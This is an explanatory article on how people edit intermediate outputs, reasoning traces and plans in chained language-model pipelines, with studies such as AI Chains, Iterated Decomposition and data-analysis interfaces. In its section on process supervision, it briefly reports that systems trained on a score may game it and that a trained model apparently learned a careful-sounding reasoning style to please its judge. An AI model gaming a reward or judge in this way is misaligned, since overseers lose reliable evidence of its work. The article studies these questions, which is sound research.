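# Human editing of intermediate steps in chained LLM pipelines: how it works and whether it catches errors

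## Chains of model steps and the points where a person can edit them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned, from a great deal of text, to continue whatever text it receives. When a task has several parts, such as finding the figures in a report and calculating with them, developers often make a separate request to the model (a call) for each part and feed the output of one call into later ones. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) named this arrangement chaining, and a task split up in this way is a chain. Its decomposition is the way the task divides into steps. An intermediate output is anything a step produces before the final answer, such as a list, a sub-answer, a search query or a partial calculation.

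Intermediate outputs are usually plain text, so software can show them to a person and let that person edit one before the next step runs. An intervention is any change a person makes to a step, an intermediate output or the order of the steps before the task ends. Interventions are meant to catch errors early, while they are small and easy to see. This works only if the person looks at the faulty step, notices the error and fixes it without spoiling what was right, and the model then uses the correction.

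In an invented example, a pharmacist wants to know whether the dose in a trial report exceeds a limit of 0.4 grams a day. A chain of three steps extracts the dose from the report, converts it to grams per day and compares the result with the limit. The report gives the dose as 250 mg twice daily, but the first step returns only "250 mg". The second step converts this to 0.25 grams a day, and the third reports that the dose is within the limit, when the true dose is 0.5 grams a day. The second and third steps handled their input correctly. A pharmacist who sees only the final answer has little reason to doubt it, but one who sees "250 mg" beside the sentence in the report can correct the error by adding "twice daily".

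Wu and colleagues trace chaining to earlier crowdsourcing workflows, in which a requester breaks a large job into small tasks and hands them to many online workers. In one such workflow, Find-Fix-Verify, some workers mark passages that need editing, others rewrite them, and a third group checks the rewriting. Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, surveyed 68 papers on crowdsourcing workflows and 39 on LLM chains. Both literatures report cascading errors, in which a mistake in one task spoils later ones.

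### Data, traces and plans

The most direct thing to edit is the text that passes between model calls. The software holds this text between steps, so a person can replace it and the next call receives the new version. LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain for building such systems, saves the state of a run after each step. According to LangChain's *Use time travel*, a developer can change a saved state and continue from there. Earlier steps keep their results, and later steps run again on a new branch that leaves the original run intact. Because this repeats the later model calls, their output may differ from the first run for reasons unrelated to the edit.

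A reasoning trace, also called a chain-of-thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. The model produces the whole trace in one call, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues left the technique out of their survey. A person normally can't intervene between steps. Instead, they edit the finished trace, and the software sends it back to the model for another round. *Vis-CoT* (2025) displays the trace as a graph in which a user can flag a bad step or attach a new one. The software then joins the unflagged steps leading to that point, adds the user's step and asks the model to continue. *Deep Interaction* (2026) also feeds a corrected trace into the next round. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) makes direct editing of the trace a design goal, but treats it as unrealistic to require users to edit every idea in a long trace.

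Some providers prevent this kind of editing. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for reasoning in its Claude models, developers never receive the raw trace. They get at most a summary written by a different model and an encrypted copy of the original, which they must return unchanged when the model is using tools. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further limit for the newest models. If a developer alters earlier messages in a conversation, the request fails unless the developer agrees to drop the reasoning that came after them. The company wants to stop others from extracting the reasoning to train rival models. Someone who wants editable steps from such a model would do better to build a chain in which each step is a separate call that returns ordinary text, and edit that text between calls.

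A plan is a list or graph of steps that a model proposes before carrying them out. Plans matter most for agents, which are models that act over many steps using tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates agents, which direct their own process, from workflows, which follow paths that a developer has fixed in code. The developer of a workflow chooses the steps and can test them beforehand. An agent may divide every task into steps in a new way, and a person can see those steps in the plan. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) represents a plan as a graph in which each node is a subtask and each link is a piece of data that one subtask needs from another. Users can change the graph before or during the run.

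A person reviewing a plan has no result to check against the source yet, so they have to judge whether the steps would answer the question if all of them were done correctly. Suppose the trial had dosed its drug by body weight, in milligrams per kilogram. The plan "extract the dose, convert it, compare it" would be faulty, even though it contains no wrong numbers, because it has no step for finding the patient's weight.

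### Checking only the answer, and approving single actions

Many systems show the user little more than a final answer, which He and colleagues call outcome-level supervision. They contrast it with process-level supervision, in which the user can see and change the steps. The difference might matter because errors can become harder to detect as they pass through the steps, as an experiment without human reviewers suggests. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a four-step pipeline (researcher, analyst, writer, reviewer) on GPT-4o mini and planted 346 wrong figures in the first step's output. In their illustration, a wrong cost figure for Boeing becomes a growth rate at the second step and a sentence about "significant cost headwinds" at the third. GPT-4o, judging each stage without the source documents, flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the first step's output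 but only 50.9% in the last. Detection fell most between the first and second steps, where raw figures became calculations.

Singh and Pawar then compared the timing of an automatic check, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for the pipeline. When the check ran only at the end, 58.4% of the errors survived, compared with 16.2% when the same check ran after every step. This gap overstates the value of checking early, because the final check could flag an error but not correct it, the checker compared figures with reference values that a human reviewer would often lack, and every error entered at the first step, which favours an early check. The fall in detection is the more reliable result, but it was measured with a model as the judge, so it doesn't show whether people also find errors easier to see near their source.

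A third practice, approving single actions, is easy to confuse with step editing because both interrupt a run. The software pauses when an agent proposes a certain kind of action, such as writing to a file or changing a database. In LangChain's *Human in the loop*, the person can approve the action, edit its details, reject it with a comment or, if the tool is meant for asking the user a question, answer directly. This pause is a checkpoint, a point where a run stops so that a person can confirm or correct it. The person reviews the proposed action, so a pharmacist asked to approve the entry "dose within limit" in a patient's record may find nothing wrong with it, because the missing "twice daily" is two steps back. Editing the action's details is a narrow intervention, and LangChain advises keeping such edits small because a large change may lead the model to reconsider its approach and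 run the tool again.

### The operations

Most interfaces for step editing offer some selection from six operations, shown here on the dose chain.

| Operation | What the pharmacist does | What runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Changes "250 mg" to "250 mg twice daily" | Conversion, comparison |
| Add | Enters a higher first-day dose that the extraction missed | Conversion, comparison |
| Delete | Removes the dose of the comparison drug, which the extraction listed by mistake | Conversion, comparison |
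| Regenerate | Runs the extraction again on the same report | All three steps |
| Choose an alternative | Asks for three readings of the dosing sentence and picks one | Conversion, comparison |
| Rewire | Connects the comparison to a step that looks up the limit on the product label, in place of a limit the model recalled | Lookup, comparison |

These operations demand different amounts of knowledge. To edit or add, the pharmacist must know the right value or be able to find it. To choose or delete, the pharmacist need only recognise a good or bad item on sight. Regenerating requires only a suspicion that something is wrong, but the second attempt may be no better than the first. A related automatic method, self-consistency, samples several answers from a model and takes the most common one. This helps when the model's mistakes vary between samples, but if the model misreads the dosing sentence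 the same way every time, the most common answer will be wrong.

Unlike the other edits, rewiring changes the chain itself, so it can affect later reports as well as the current one. He and colleagues also let users merge two or more subtasks, split one in two, or describe a change in words and have the model redraw all or part of the plan. Merging and splitting combine the simpler operations. When the model redraws the plan, it does part of the editing, and its revision then needs to be reviewed.

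### How errors spread

Error propagation is the spread of an error from one step to the steps that depend on it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how this happens in agents. A missing filter or a wrong identifier enters the record of the run, later steps reuse it as if it were correct, and the output is internally consistent but wrong. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that a chain is correct, as in the dose example, where every line follows from the one before.

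Small error rates add up quickly over a chain of steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all t steps succeed with probability p^t. Ten steps that are each 95% reliable all succeed with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 99% per step, the figure is about 90%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to calculate the number of steps at which the chance of a faultless run falls to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). The chance falls to 50% between 13 and 14 steps at 95% reliability and at about 69 steps at 99%, so a gain of four percentage points per step makes the feasible task about five times as long.

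The formula assumes that each step has the same independent chance of success and that the model never recovers from an error. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions and then test them. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, and had them keep a running total as words came in. They planted errors in the record of earlier turns to see whether past mistakes led to new ones. When models answered without a reasoning trace, accuracy at the hundredth turn fell as the share of planted errors rose, even for very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on showed no such effect. This protection is limited, because the test scored only whether each new addition was right, given the total before it, and an error already in the total would still carry forward.

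Assuming that steps fail independently can also make a chain look less reliable than it is. Suppose that half of all trial reports are clearly written and every step succeeds on them, while the other half are muddled and each step succeeds 90% of the time. The average reliability of a step is still 95%, but all ten steps succeed in about 67% of cases, because the failures cluster in the muddled reports. Some errors are also harmless. For example, if a dose of 250 mg twice daily is misread as 300 mg, it is over the limit either way. The 60% figure illustrates how errors accumulate, but it is a poor forecast for any particular system.

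By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who makes one of the ten steps perfect raises the chance of a faultless run only from 60% to 63%. The gain is much larger if the reviewer corrects the step that is most often wrong.

### When a review helps and when it hurts

A person who reviews a step can also make it worse. A damaging edit is an intervention that turns a correct step into a wrong one, and an accounting of step editing has to set such edits against the repairs. The formula below is an illustration, put together for this purpose and not taken from a study. Let e be the chance that the step under review is wrong, d the chance that the person notices when it is, r the chance that the repair is right, and c the chance of carry-through, meaning that the later steps and the final answer change as the correction implies they should. Let f be the chance that the person spoils a step that was correct.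 If everything else in the chain is right, and damaging edits always carry through, the review changes the final answer's chance of being right by

e·d·r·c − (1 − e)·f

The first term counts wrong steps that end in a right answer, which happens only when all four conditions are met. If the person accepts the wrong output, which is over-reliance, or repairs it incorrectly, the answer stays wrong. The second term counts correct steps that the review made wrong.

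The values in this example are invented; later sections give the evidence for each term. If d = 0.6, r = 0.8, c = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the product d·r·c is 0.384, so the review rescues a little over a third of the wrong steps. If the step is wrong one time in five (e = 0.20), the gain is 0.077 and the damage 0.040, so the answer's chance of being right rises by about 3.7 points. If the step is wrong one time in twenty, the same review lowers that chance by about 2.8 points, because there are fewer wrong steps to rescue and more correct ones to spoil. The gain and damage cancel near e = 0.115.

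Published work on models that revise their own answers uses the same accounting. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) multiply the share of wrong answers by the rates of detection and repair, then subtract the share of right answers multiplied by the rates of false alarm and damage. The product of the false-alarm and damage rates corresponds to f. They need no carry-through term because the revised answer is the final one. They also found that much of the apparent effect of self-revision came from whether software could extract an answer from the model's text before or after the revision. Studies of human editing could have the same problem, because rerunning the model after an edit gives it a second chance to produce a readable answer.

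Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, write the sum in terms of the probability of keeping a right answer and the probability of fixing a wrong one. They show that if both stay constant, repeated rounds of revision move accuracy towards a fixed level, wherever it started. With the invented values above, that level is 88.5%, the same as the break-even point. Review would raise accuracy towards that level for a step that is right 80% of the time, and lower it towards that level for a step that is right 95% of the time. They tested the theory on models, however, and people looking at the same step for the third time are unlikely to keep constant rates.

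Halving the rate of damaging edits, f, from 5% to 2.5% would lower the break-even point from 11.5% to 6.1%, with d still at 0.6. Raising d to 1, so that the reviewer noticed every wrong step, would lower it only to about 7.2% if f stayed at 5%.

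## Correcting one run and repairing the chain itself

When the pharmacist changes "250 mg" to "250 mg twice daily", the chain gives the right answer for that report, but the extraction step is unchanged and may drop the frequency from the next report too. The pharmacist could instead reword the step's prompt, the instruction the model receives, to ask for the dose and how often patients took it. Rewording the prompt or changing the decomposition repairs the chain itself, because every later report passes through the new version.

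A repair affects every later run, so it can fix errors nobody has noticed but can also introduce new ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the extraction step drops the frequency in 8% of reports. The new prompt fixes three-quarters of those cases, but in another 1% of reports it leads the model to attach the wrong drug's frequency to a dose that used to come out right. Over 200 reports, it fixes 12 and breaks 2. Correcting by hand could fix all 16 faulty cases, but only if somebody notices each one. A pharmacist who corrects a run has the report open and can see whether the new value is right, while nobody may ever look at the 2 reports that the new prompt broke. A repair therefore needs a test on a set of cases with known answers.

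*Tuning the Stochastic Machine* (2026), an engineer's account of daily work with AI models, recommends fixing the case at hand first, and writing a rule afterwards only if the rule would prevent at least two different future errors. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) records 118 failures by the AI agents that maintained one person's document repository, nearly all of them within six weeks. In 57 cases, the fix only corrected the affected record. The other 61 led to a lasting change, either a written rule (23) or code such as an automatic check (38).

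### The interface in AI Chains

Wu and colleagues built an interface that allows both kinds of change. Their running example is blunt feedback on presentations by someone called Alex, who puts too much text on the slides, wanders from topic to topic and doesn't engage the audience. The task is to turn the feedback into a friendly paragraph with concrete suggestions for each problem. A single call to the model produced a mostly impersonal paragraph that didn't offer suggestions for all three problems.

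Their chain has three steps: a splitting step turns the feedback into a list of problems, an ideation step lists suggestions for each problem, and a composing step writes the paragraph from the problems and suggestions. A separate call handles each problem in the ideation step, so the suggestions for one can't influence those for another. The user can delete or reword suggestions before the model writes the paragraph.

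Each step is one of eight primitive operations, all narrow enough for a single model call. Wu and colleagues derived these operations from 73 existing demonstrations of what language models could do.

| Purpose | Operation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Check the input | Classification | Decide whether a question has an answer |
| Get new content from the model | Factual query | Give the population of a US state |
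| | Generation | Write a two-sentence horror story about breakfast |
| | Ideation | List ways to improve a slide with too much text |
| Reorganise the input | Information extraction | Pull the airport codes out of a travel request |
| | Rewriting | Turn a first-person text into the third person |
| | Split points | Turn a paragraph of feedback into a list of problems |
| | Compose points | Turn problems and suggestions into one paragraph |

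They chose these operations to work around three weaknesses of models at the time: poor reasoning over several steps, repetition in long texts, and sensitivity to the wording of a prompt. Each operation comes with a prompt template and a default temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The default is 0 for classification and 0.7 for ideation, which benefits from variety.

Users can rewrite the prompt of a single step, add, delete or edit items in a step's output, or add, remove and reconnect steps. Editing a step's output also changes the input of any other step that uses the same data. This corrects one run, whereas changing a prompt or the arrangement of steps repairs the chain, provided the user keeps the change for later inputs. Early testers often made small fixes to the data between steps, so Wu and colleagues made that data editable in place. Users have to switch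 to a separate editing mode to change the structure, because a structural change can overwrite the chain.

Correcting a run and repairing the chain sometimes overlap. Each list in the interface has a label, which forms part of the prompts. One participant in the study renamed a list from "types of interactions" to "places where conversation might occur", hoping for language flashcards grouped by airport, restaurant and street. The new label changed the instructions, and therefore the results throughout the rest of the chain, even though renaming a list looks like tidying up the data.

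### A comparison with a single text box

Wu and colleagues tested the interface on 20 people at a large software company, including engineers, linguists, designers and data analysts. None was a machine-learning specialist, and half had never written a prompt. Each participant did one task twice, once with a chain and once with Sandbox, a single text box where the user writes a prompt, runs the model and edits the result. The task was either the feedback for Alex or a set of at least ten English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Both interfaces ran Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model and came with starter prompts. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and allowed up to 25 minutes with each.

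Two raters, who didn't know which interface had produced which result, then compared each participant's pair. One preferred the chained result in 17 of the 20 pairs and the other in 16. Participants took an average of 14.6 minutes with the chain and 12.4 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the system at 6.2 with the chain and 4.5 with Sandbox.

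Participants using the chain also less often repeated a run with no change beyond formatting in the hope of a better result. Such repeats made up 36% of runs on average, compared with 51% in Sandbox. When participants did change something, 77% of edits with the chain were curation, or refining existing text, compared with 41% in Sandbox. They threw the output away in 18% of edits with the chain and 45% in Sandbox, and wrote new content from scratch in 5% and 14%, respectively.

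The 77% covers more than corrections to intermediate outputs. Wu and colleagues classified edits by comparing the text before and after each run, and in the chain condition their curating category combined changes to instructions, labels and data. The figure therefore doesn't separate corrections to a single run from repairs to the chain.

Participants' comments while working show more clearly how they handled single steps. Wu and colleagues saw them use steps in a way similar to unit tests, which programmers write to check one small part of a program by itself. Participants ran a step, read its output and traced a bad final result to its source. People making flashcards deleted topics unrelated to travel, such as education, before the model could write sentences about them. One noticed that the topic "accommodation" led to more useful sentences than "topics related to public transportation",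 which suggested shortening the second to "public transportation". In Sandbox, a participant who tried to build the same sequence of steps by hand ended up with a long, tangled prompt and felt "very nervous to edit anything".

However, nine participants found the chain more complex and harder to learn, and four weren't sure how a change to one entry would affect the final result. At the end, the researchers invited everyone to change the chain itself. Fifteen proposed at least one change, and 11 got one of their own running. Nobody measured whether the altered chains were better, so this shows only that people without specialist training can make such changes.

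The study provides little evidence on whether editing catches errors. A friendly paragraph has no correct version, and although a French translation can be wrong, the raters judged which result best met the task's goals and did not count mistakes. The study also cannot separate the effect of editing from the effect of decomposition, because Sandbox lacked both the ready-made steps and the chance to edit between them. Separating the two would have required a third condition in which the same chain ran from start to finish without stopping.

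A small demonstration in the same work suggests that decomposition alone could account for part of the preference. Wu and colleagues built a chain to find and fix design errors in the code for charts. On five test cases, it identified the broken design rule every time and produced a useful fix twice. With a single call, the model reasoned correctly about one case at most. Five cases are very few, and one of the researchers judged the results. LaMDA is also from GPT-3's generation. A 2026 model can write Alex's paragraph in one call, so the advantage the raters saw in 2022 may have shrunk or disappeared.

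### Repairing a chain step by step

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) studied repair on tasks that do have right answers. They worked at Ought, which developed Elicit, a literature-review assistant, and they wanted Elicit to answer questions about scientific papers more accurately. Their method is a loop. A developer starts with the simplest chain that could do the task and runs it on papers for which people have already written correct answers. When the chain gets an answer wrong, the developer looks through the intermediate outputs for the step that failed, improves it and runs the whole set again. Improving a step may mean rewording its prompt, giving it more context or dividing it into smaller steps.

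A single run can involve thousands of model calls, so finding the faulty one requires software. The team built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source program that records the inputs and outputs of the functions in a chain as it runs. ICE shows the calls as an expandable tree and as a table for comparing all calls to one function. Selecting a call shows its exact prompt, answer and underlying code.

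One of the tasks was to report adherence in clinical trials, meaning how many participants in each group kept to the treatment. Elicit's existing chain had two steps. A small ranking model, monoT5, selected the paragraph that seemed most relevant, and a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002 wrote an answer from that paragraph alone. The chain got 53% of answers right. Of the 64 wrong answers, 51 stated that the paper didn't mention adherence when it did. The traces showed that all 51 errors came from the selection step, which had passed on a paragraph that didn't contain the answer.

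The developers then replaced the paragraphs that the chain had selected with the correct ones, and left the answering step alone. Accuracy rose to 77%. Because the selection step was corrected perfectly in every run, this is the upper limit for any repair to that step. Almost a quarter of the answers would still be wrong because of errors in the answering step. Correcting runs can thus help a developer find out which step to repair. *DoVer* (2025), a debugging system for groups of agents, uses this method routinely. A model proposes where a failed run went wrong, and the system edits that point and runs the task again. It then sorts the results by whether the run succeeded, the agents did not follow the new instruction, or the edit took effect without solving the problem.

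Reppert and colleagues took the selection step through several versions. First they trained a small model on examples that experts had checked. It raised the accuracy of selection from 72% to 94%, but needed fresh examples for every new question and was harder to interpret. They then found a method that needed almost no examples. For each paragraph, the program measures how readily text-davinci-002 would respond with a fixed sentence, "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If the sentence consists of t tokens (words or parts of words) and the model gives the i-th token probability p_i after the ones before it, the paragraph's score is

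exp((1/t) · Σ log p_i)

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities. A low score means that the model would find the sentence surprising, so the paragraph probably does contain the answer. The chain keeps every paragraph whose score is low enough, where the old version kept only one.

With this method, the share of relevant paragraphs that reached the answering step rose from 9% to 76%, and final-answer accuracy rose from 53% to 61%. The accuracy gain was about a third of what perfect selection would have brought. The developers next added a pruning step, in which the model reviewed all the selected paragraphs together and dropped those it didn't need. This cut accuracy on adherence back to 54%, but pruning helped on a related task, listing the experiments in a paper, where accuracy rose from 55% to 60%.

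The last gain came from improving the answering step, where some answers were too vague, for example reporting good compliance but omitting the daily intake of about 400 kilocalories given in the paper. The developers added a few expert-written answers to the prompt as examples of the detail they wanted, and accuracy on adherence reached 70%.

### How much the repairs achieved

Each row of the table compares how Elicit's original two-step chain and the developers' best version performed on held-out test sets.

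| Task | Test items | Original chain | Best chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| List the experiments in a paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| List the groups in each trial | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Report adherence for each group | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions on language-processing papers (QASPER) | 100 | 38% | 69% |

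The gains are large, but some of the test sets are tiny. On the placebo descriptions, the chain got 5 of 20 answers right before the repairs and 13 after. The 135 adherence answers come from a smaller number of papers, and answers from the same paper tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than 135 independent answers would.

The developers may also have seen the test sets before the final scoring. The errors that Reppert and colleagues give as their reason for changing a step match the test sets exactly: 14 wrong classifications out of 48, 15 wrong descriptions out of 20, and 64 wrong adherence answers out of 135. They may have counted these errors afterwards, for the write-up, but if the developers studied the test papers while making repairs, the final scores are too high. The table for the clinical-trial tasks also reports the best of seven versions, chosen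 by test-set score, which tends to inflate the result too.

The best check on this is QASPER, a public collection of questions about language-processing papers rather than clinical trials. The developers applied the methods they had worked out for trials to 100 of its questions, changing little except the examples in the prompt. The new selection method alone raised accuracy from 38% to 55%, and adding the expert examples raised it to 69%. The four versions they tried ranked in the same order as they had on adherence. This is good evidence that a repair can help with cases its developers never saw, which correcting a single run cannot do.

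Not every repair carried over as well. On the placebo descriptions, a version with the new selection method got 10% right, compared with 25% for the original chain. With 20 items, that is a difference of three answers, so it may be chance, but it gives no sign of the improvement seen elsewhere. Repairs can also introduce new errors. On adherence, the repaired chain wrongly answered that the paper didn't mention it 18 times, down from 51, but reported adherence when the paper gave no such information 12 times, up from 6.

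The size of these gains may depend partly on how little text the model could handle at once. Reppert and colleagues explain that their decompositions helped mostly by making better use of long documents. With text-davinci-002, the prompt and answer together were limited to 4,096 tokens, too few for a whole paper, whereas models in 2026 can read one in a single call. The lesson about locating faults doesn't depend on this limit.

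Developers did all of this, and they could read code, rewrite any step and check the result against correct answers. An ordinary user of Elicit has none of these advantages. The study therefore shows what informed repair can do, but not whether a user who sees the same steps without the correct answers would find the same faults.

### Lessons that don't carry over

The pharmacist might try to repair the chain by telling it what went wrong. Many agents now store such corrections, but they don't always follow them. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, collected corrections that users had given to coding agents, such as requests to clean up temporary files, and built 19 new tasks to which 29 of these preferences applied. Six models followed 31.6% of the preferences when nobody had mentioned them, and 55.0% when the prompt contained the rules in plain language. Compliance reached 70.1%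 when each rule also stated when it applied and a checker tested the agent's work against it. Sometimes an agent repeated a rule in its plan and then broke it. These preferences were about how to work, so the figures may not hold for corrections of factual errors.

A change to an agent's code or prompt has a more lasting effect, but it may not fix the failure that prompted it. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examined public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a model reads the record of one failed task and proposes a general improvement to the agent's code. Across 145 such changes, the new version solved the task that had prompted the change 8.3% of the time and the agent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time, so there was no sign that reading about a particular failure helped to fix it. In the main run on a set of software tasks, a typical change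 repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6.

Models rather than people made those changes, and the system asked them for general improvements rather than fixes for the specific failure. In the same work's experiments with small models, accuracy on new questions rose mainly where the failures had an identifiable cause that the editor could fix, such as a wrong rule that the researcher had planted in the instructions. The adherence chain was such a case, since one weak step accounted for 51 of its 64 errors. When errors are scattered over many steps and have different causes, there is much less to repair in the chain, and correcting single runs may be a better use of a person's time.

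Repairs can also go out of date. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five of the logged failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, with and without the fix, three times each. The agent finished four of the tasks. In three of those, the failure didn't occur even without the fix, and only an automatic check for outdated counts in the documentation still made a difference. This is a reason to retest repairs when the model changes and to remove those that no longer have an effect.

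Reppert and colleagues expected that models would eventually take over diagnosis and repair. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) automated much of this work in *GEPA*. Their program runs a chain on a few examples and works through its steps in turn. It shows a model the step's current prompt, the trace and the score, and the model writes a new prompt. The program keeps the new prompt only if the score on those examples improves, and then tests it on a separate set. Somebody who knows what a right answer looks like still has to supply the examples and a way of scoring the answers.

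### The argument for supervising the process

Reppert and colleagues wanted to do more than improve Elicit's answers. They present their workflow as a form of process supervision, a term that here also covers rewarding a model's steps in training. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues for supervising process rather than outcomes, using examples from outside computing. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed.

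The first argument concerns tasks whose outcomes nobody can observe in time. Developers can't wait 30 years for a policy's results to train a system that forecasts them, but a person can judge today whether a forecast rests on sound evidence and reasoning. The second argument is that a capable enough system trained to score well on some measure of success may find ways to raise its score without doing the task better. If developers instead build each component for a role they understand, and judge it by how well it fills that role, there is no overall score to game. Both arguments assume that a long task can be divided into short ones that make sense by themselves.

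Ought also explains why this approach might lose out to end-to-end training. Tuning all the components together for one overall score almost always improves that score, but the components lose their separate meanings in the process. Image recognition and language processing both moved from structured systems to systems trained as a whole.

In *Iterated Decomposition*, the developers had the correct answers throughout and used them to decide which steps to change and which versions to keep. In effect, they applied outcome feedback by hand to a system whose steps they could see. Their success supports the claim that visible steps make it easier to explain and repair a wrong answer, but it doesn't test whether people can supervise steps well without answers to check against, which is the claim that matters for long-range forecasts.

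In one case, a sensible plan was a poor guide to what worked. To decide whether a trial used a placebo, the developers modelled part of the chain on their own reasoning: list the groups in the trial, then ask whether one of them received a placebo. A reviewer would probably have approved this plan. But traces from running it showed that it contributed almost nothing, because whenever it found a placebo group, it also concluded that participants might have known which group they were in, and so it answered "unclear". Nearly all of the improvement came from putting the question to every paragraph separately and combining the answers. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label", with no language model, got 94% right, two trials fewer than the full chain.

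A model can get every step right and still reach a wrong answer. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 measurement by Press and colleagues on questions that combine several facts. When a model answered every sub-question correctly, it still got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time. Models have improved greatly since, but a reviewer who only approves each step separately hasn't checked how the steps fit together.

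The case studies offer no evidence about gaming, because nobody trained the chains as a whole to maximise a score. Work on training suggests that judgements of the process can be gamed too. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o mini judging its reasoning traces. The trained model often wrote as if thinking out loud, and the researchers suspect that the judge had rewarded a careful-sounding style instead of correct steps. They favour fixed checks that test each claim against known facts, where such checks exist. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that rewarding steps can lead to needlessly long reasoning.

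The benefit of supervising the process may depend on how closely the steps determine the outcome. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues this mathematically for models that reason before giving a verdict. The argument rests on how uncertain the outcome remains once one knows which steps were correct. In mathematics, almost no uncertainty remains, so a model trained only on outcomes must also learn something about the steps. Where steps and outcome are only loosely connected, training on outcomes need not teach a model anything about its steps, and human checking of the process can add more. Long-range forecasts and policy decisions are plausible examples, though reviewers of these have no answer key to help them find the step that failed.

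## Interfaces for editing reasoning and assumptions

Unlike Elicit's developers, a person using a chain or a chatbot for their own work can see only what the interface shows. In the dose example, the pharmacist could see "250 mg" but not the mistaken assumption that this was the total for a day. If the interface had displayed "Assumption: the stated dose is the daily total", the pharmacist could have checked it against the report and corrected it.

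Designers of interfaces for editing reasoning have to decide how large each step should be. Small steps are easy to check, but a long list of them takes patience and makes the overall approach harder to see. Designers also choose how to display the reasoning. Plain text keeps the order in which the model wrote it, a tree groups it by topic, and a graph can show which steps depend on which. Assumptions, meaning anything the model takes for granted that the user didn't state, can be shown separately or left within the steps. After an edit, the software can rerun everything that follows or only the parts that depend on the change.

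Interfaces also differ in whose reasoning they display. *NeuroSync* (2025) shows the model's understanding of a programming task as a graph, which the user can correct before the model writes any code. *CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead graphs the user's own beliefs, preferences and constraints, such as a link from the size of a travelling group to the type of accommodation and then to the budget. It makes small changes to the graph automatically and larger ones only with the user's approval. Each system was tested with 12 participants. CogInstrument's participants reported more agency and trust than with ordinary chat, but these ratings don't show whether their plans were better.

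### Assumptions beside the code

In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) first observed 15 people who regularly analysed data. Each spent about an hour on one of four jobs, such as cleaning a dataset or training a model to predict heart disease, using ChatGPT with a plugin that ran its code. Participants wrote 301 prompts. They used 106 to try to steer the model, including 36 that corrected an assumption it had made. One participant, for example, had to explain that a row could belong to several classes, not just the closest one. They used another 76 prompts to explore the data and 57 to help check results. All the prompts went into a single conversation, so side questions got mixed in with the task. Participants often wanted an undo button, and some typed requests such as "undo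 the last step" instead.

The researchers then built two interfaces on GPT-4 Turbo. Both list the model's assumptions as editable text and pair each one with the model's planned action.

Stepwise shows one subgoal at a time, such as cleaning a column or filtering the rows. The user can edit, add, remove or reorder the assumptions and actions for that subgoal. The model then writes the code and the software runs it. The user can change the code and inspect the resulting data before working on the next subgoal.

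Phasewise covers the whole task in three phases. The user first sees assumptions about the relevant columns and the desired output, with summary statistics available for each column. The model then uses these assumptions to write a plan, including optional steps that the user can tick, and uses the plan to write code for the entire task. The user can edit each phase before moving to the next.

For example, one task in the later experiment asked for the 20 most popular Korean dramas with only one genre, and the model wrongly counted "Unknown" as a genre. A Phasewise user can see that value in the statistics for the genre column before any code exists, which is how one participant found it. A Stepwise user might not see the problem until they reach the subgoal that deals with genres.

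For the experiment, 18 people from a large research university, all proficient in Python, did two tasks with each interface and two with a chat system modelled on ChatGPT's data analysis tool. The chat system also listed its assumptions, but users could change them only by writing another prompt. The researchers chose and altered the tasks so that each contained two problems the model would miss. Without human help, all three systems failed every task in ten trial runs. Participants had 15 minutes per task and said when they thought the result was correct. If it wasn't, the researcher gave them a hint about a remaining problem and they continued.

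| Outcome | Chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Tasks not completed | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Hints needed after a participant declared success | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Mean time on completed tasks | 543 s | 658 s | 588 s |

Participants completed 101 of the 108 tasks, but the hints told them what they had missed, so the number of hints is a better guide to undetected errors than the completion rate. They received 8 hints with Stepwise and 13 with chat, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.61), and they left more tasks uncompleted with Stepwise. The differences in time weren't significant either. With 18 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

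The ratings were clearer: participants felt more in control with Stepwise and Phasewise than with chat, and found it easier to verify the model's work and to step in when it went wrong. They didn't feel more successful, and Phasewise left them more overwhelmed by information than chat did. An early version of the paper described Stepwise as giving "enhanced control". In the published version, Kazemitabaar and colleagues changed this to "higher perceived control" and added that future work should measure actual control.

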